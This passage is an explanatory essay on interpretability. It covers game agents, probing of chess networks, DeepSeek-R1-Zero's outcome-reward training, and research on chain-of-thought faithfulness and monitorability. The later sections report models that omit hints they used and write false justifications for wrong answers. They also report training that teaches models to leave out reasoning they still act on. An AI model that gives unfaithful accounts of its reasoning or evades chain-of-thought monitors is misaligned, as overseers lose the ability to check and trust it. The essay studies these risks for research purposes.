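| That things of the same kind look alike | 7.6 minutes | nearly doubled |
| Which things are objects at all | 7.7 minutes | no significant change |
| All of these | 20 minutes | not tested |

People were still far more efficient than the agent. In the original smaller game, they needed about 3,000 actions and the agent needed about 4 million. Without the familiar graphics, people needed about 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million.

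The agent's one weakness probably came from its convolutional layers, which people designed to detect the same patterns everywhere on the screen. Dubey and colleagues suggest that this design acts as an assumption that things that look alike behave alike. An agent trained without human examples can therefore still depend on a human assumption through its architecture.

The agent learns about as quickly when the graphics hide what each object is, so it doesn't need to know that fire is dangerous. Someone who watches the trained agent avoid a fire might still explain its behavior that way. The experiment measured learning speed, averaged over successful runs, so it doesn't show how a trained agent represents the fire or whether researchers would find that agent hard to explain.

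### Human concepts in early and late layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. The study seems to show human concepts disappearing as the network computes its move. However, the network learned to reproduce evaluations by Stockfish instead of training by self-play, so the study can't show what happens when a learner has to do without outside knowledge.

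The researchers chose six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They fitted three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. The logistic regression probes were 70–85% accurate in the early layers and 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would be about 50% accurate if positions with and without the concept are equally common.

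Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers use increasingly alien representations. But a concept can also become harder to detect in later layers because the network has already used it, as may happen with material in AlphaZero. Two of the three probes read only the activations from which the network scores its move, so the concept might remain in other activations. The third probe read the whole sequence, but it did poorly even in the early layers. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with the raw board or an untrained network, so some of the early accuracy may come from the arrangement of the pieces. And in both Go networks, the terms from human comments were easiest to predict from the later layers.

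The researchers also tested the concepts in Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. Expert players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to ordinary chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on these positions, although the paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%. With the most accurate type of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

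The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. Some of the drop could come from the probes, which they fitted to one collection of positions and tested on another chosen by different people. The network's play is better evidence, because it falls from grandmaster level towards amateur level in Chess960, so its skill clearly depends on familiar kinds of position. A network could develop that dependence without human moves as training targets, so self-taught networks may have the same problem.

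### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons tests whether human knowledge makes explanations more successful. Results from separate networks suggest that it isn't necessary. The Sokoban agent learned without human solutions, yet researchers have explained its planning in more detail than anyone has explained Leela's. Human concepts aren't sufficient either, since a Leela network represented both facts that made a checkmate work but preferred another move. These networks differ in task, size and architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human data.

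A direct test would train the same architecture with and without human data and examine both versions with the same tools. Nobody appears to have published one. DeepMind's Go comparison kept the architecture the same but measured only predictions and playing strength. Tomlin and colleagues come closest on the internal side, because they used the same probes on both networks, but the architectures differed. The experiment could work as follows:

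1. Train several copies of one network to predict human moves, and several to predict the choices of a self-play search. Start each copy from different random weights.
2. Train another group on positions from human games, with a search supplying the moves. This separates the effect of seeing human positions from that of copying human decisions.
3. Compare copies of equal strength as well as copies with equal amounts of training.
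4. Fit the same probes and transcoders to every copy, using both human and self-play positions, and include untrained networks as controls.
5. Use the resulting explanations to predict how each copy will respond to new positions and interventions. The people making the predictions shouldn't know how it was trained.

The copies with different random starts are essential because two self-taught networks may already differ in how easy they are to explain. Human data would matter only if its effect were larger than that difference. The last step could also show that two groups contain the same concepts, but that explanations based on those concepts predict one group better.

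Monroe and colleagues have trained a nearly matched pair of small chess networks, one on human games and one on Leela's self-play games. Both have eight layers with 256 activations per square, but they differ in the width of their feed-forward parts and in some inputs, such as the players' ratings. The human-trained network took about a week to train on two graphics processors, and the Leela-trained network took about four days on one. Their paper compares how well networks of this kind perform, but not how well explanations of the two networks predict their moves. Training at this size takes little compute, so most of the work would be building and testing the explanations.

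## Outcome reward applied to a model trained on human text

Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human text, and many are then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. That reward is nearly as sparse as the result of a chess game, but when this training starts, the network already contains far more human-supplied structure than AlphaZero did. These models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If training with this reward leaves the chain of thought readable, and it accurately describes how the model reaches its answers, people could explain much of the policy by reading it.

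### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the company DeepSeek tested how far outcome reward alone can take a model trained on human text. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

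Its reward had two equally weighted parts. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. For format, the model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags. Neither part scored the content of the reasoning. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. The rules give each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$.
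3. Each answer gets an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, which compares it with the other 15.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a useful step and a pointless detour in the same correct answer get the same credit, much like the moves of a route in the grid. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the accuracy reward provides no signal.

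The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. At one bit per answer, the accuracy reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. By comparison, the base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew much longer, and more of them included checks, alternative approaches and the word "wait". Both the score and the length jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, so part of the growth came from the higher limit.

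The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward didn't discourage this, since any text that led to the right answer scored the same. A weak penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the writing could drift a long way over the whole run.

### What DeepSeek changed for R1

To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, from the same base. It first imitated a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Reinforcement learning followed, with an additional reward for keeping to one language:

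$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones gets a language reward of 0.9 if the target language is English. DeepSeek added this number to the rest of the reward. When all 16 answers to a question are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only in the language term, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences.

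R1 then went through another round of imitation and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The imitation round used a mixed set of about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The table shows percentage scores on AIME, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a test of following instructions (IF-Eval).

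| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after imitating readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after reinforcement with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1 after the second round of imitation | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1, final version | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The large drop in the second row comes from imitation, and Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of examples. Because the stages differ in several ways, the table doesn't show how much the language reward alone lowered performance. A separate experiment compared training with and without that reward, and Guo and colleagues describe the loss in performance as slight. Mixing languages may have helped the model a little, or the additional reward may have diverted training from accuracy.

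The language reward also measures only one aspect of readability. A chain of thought written entirely in English would get the maximum language reward even if nobody could follow it.

### How much R1-Zero owed to human text

In January 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested R1-Zero and R1 on ARC-AGI-1, its own set of unfamiliar abstract puzzles. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, with little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's reasoning. It concludes that models don't need human examples to reason accurately and legibly in domains where answers are easy to check.

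This counter-evidence is useful but informal, because ARC Prize doesn't say how it judged coherence. Both observations may be right, since DeepSeek saw languages mix particularly when the training questions came in several languages, and a test in a single language would show less mixing.

The conclusion that human examples are unnecessary needs a larger qualification. R1-Zero was not trained on worked examples between its base training and reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues say that the base training included a lot of mathematics and code, including a significant amount of written reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The training text was also mostly Chinese and English, which the researchers think may explain why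 the model mixed languages.

ARC Prize suggests that training on outcome reward can create a private language for reasoning. R1-Zero's mixing of two languages in its reasoning is weak evidence for that, since both are ordinary human languages. R1-Zero started with human words for the things it reasoned about, whereas AlphaZero had to build its own representation of king safety.

### Which features reinforcement changes

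If the base model already knows so much, outcome reward might change little inside it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, at 13 points while it trained on mathematics problems. They used sparse autoencoders, the tool that rewrites activations as a few features from a large dictionary. A new autoencoder at each point would have numbered its features differently, so they trained one per layer on activations from all versions of the model together and then froze it. Each feature $f$ kept the same direction throughout, and its drift is the change in its average activation from the start of training to the end:

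$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. For comparison, the study's threshold for calling a feature strongly active on a token is 0.5. The features that grew mostly concern layout: the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and arithmetic operators. Those that shrank concern connecting text and the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

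Du and colleagues tested whether the growing features cause the improvement by adding the features' directions to the base model's activations. They graded answers both strictly, requiring the right result in the specified wrapper, and leniently, ignoring the wrapper.

| | Correct under strict grading | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
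| Model after reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Adding a few directions had about the same effect as training. (The paper's summary gives the recovery as around 80% of the gain, but these figures put it slightly above 100%.) Lenient scores changed much less in both cases, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

Training for another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Deleting these features substantially lowered accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Adding a fixed amount of a few features can evidently reproduce a formatting habit more easily than a calculation whose steps depend on one another.

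Another experiment tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that training seemed to fix. The researchers took 29 school-level problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. This is a lenient test, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Raising such a low chance to near certainty is still a large change in behaviour, even if the model gains no new ability.

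These results may not carry over to R1-Zero, which is more than 400 times larger and was trained for far longer on harder problems. Du and colleagues also recorded the activations for the autoencoder at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything, so their drift figures may not reflect changes that appear only partway through the reasoning.

### Readable text and true accounts

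Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question includes a note that an expert chose C. The note must have influenced the answer. If the chain of thought argues for C on its merits and never mentions the note, it is readable but omits what caused the switch. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

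Anthropic ran tests of this kind in April 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, DeepSeek's R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it used one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. R1 left out the hint most of the time even though DeepSeek had trained it specifically to write readable reasoning. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

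Reasoning that leaves out a hint isn't always unfaithful. Exame also reports a July 2026 reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The 39% figure is therefore better read as how often R1 acknowledged hints than as how often its reasoning was faithful.

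Researchers can also alter the text, as they do with activations. If a model gives the same answer after its chain of thought is cut short, the missing part wasn't necessary. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reviews studies in which such cuts often left the answer unchanged, and others in which outcome reward raised accuracy without making the text faithful or causally important. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model takes shortcuts it seldom mentions.

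One reason to expect this is that a chain of thought affects the reward only to the extent that it helps produce the right answer. On a hard problem, the model may need the text to store intermediate results, so the text must contain at least part of the calculation. If the problem is easy, the model may compute the answer in its activations before writing any text, and the reward is then the same whatever explanation it writes.

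### Gains early in training

Training can nevertheless make a chain of thought more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied monitorability, or how well a reader of the text can detect a particular fact about the model, such as its reliance on a hint. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, for 800 steps on different kinds of problems, and rewarded only accuracy and format. Another language model read the chains of thought, and its score was the share of true cases it detected multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly let pass. Detecting 80% and correctly passing 75% gives 0.60, while flagging everything gives 0.

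| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column uses the best score within the first 300 steps, so random variation between checkpoints would make it positive even without a trend. The differences between kinds of training are more informative. Instruction-following training helped most, even when it came late. Six hundred steps of it, after training on everything else, brought the larger model's best score to 0.639, compared with 0.542 without it. Better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability, and in some cases the two moved in opposite directions.

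Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to a stronger dependence of the answer on the reasoning. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt might also mention the hint more often. The reasoning text could then become more informative without contributing more to the computation.

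Both models had also learned to imitate long chains of thought before this training began, so the study doesn't show what outcome reward does to a base model like the one behind R1-Zero. The gains may also be specific to text. In models that also take images, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the reasoning generally became less faithful during reinforcement learning.

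### Predicting the effect from the reward

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what is rewarded. Work from 2026 on predicting when training damages chains of thought separates reward for the final output from any reward for the text of the reasoning. The two conflict if text that describes the computation the task requires cannot score highly.

In one experiment, a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips. A reward for brevity conflicted with the task because it pushed the model into abbreviations that made its reasoning ambiguous. A reward for writing in capital letters would not conflict, since a model can describe any computation in capitals. A reward for sound individual steps should help, because writing sound steps also leads to better answers. In this experiment and another with computer code, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed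 high under the others. Rewards that penalise what a model writes can also teach it to leave out reasoning it still acts on.

By this reasoning, R1's language reward should be harmless, because a model can describe the same steps in one language as in two. But the scheme doesn't explain why R1-Zero became hard to read when the only part of its text that was rewarded was the tags. Under the scheme, reasoning starts out transparent, and the test is whether a reader can still recover it. A mixture of English and Chinese could pass that test, especially if the reader is another language model, and still be unpleasant for someone who knows only one of the languages.

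### OpenAI's results across generations of models

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about OpenAI's own models. According to Inc. Russia, these ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study measured how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning and how well it can control the form of its chain of thought, but didn't measure readability directly. A model that can solve problems without written reasoning has less need to put its calculation in the text, and one with more control over the text could produce reasoning that reflects its computation less closely.

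Base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call the measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that training after the base stage reduced a model's control over its reasoning, so the effect of reinforcement learning on control may depend on the model and the training data.

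The forecast is compatible with the gains that Xiong and colleagues found. They followed single models through a few hundred steps, while OpenAI compared training choices over several generations. Each model could become easier to read early in its reinforcement learning even as each new generation starts from a base that needs to write down less. Computing costs also favor models that write less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found longer reasoning easier to monitor, and Inc. Russia notes that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, but needs more computation. A developer could choose the smaller model to get more text to read, but someone would still have to change the text or the activations to check that the answer depends on the text.
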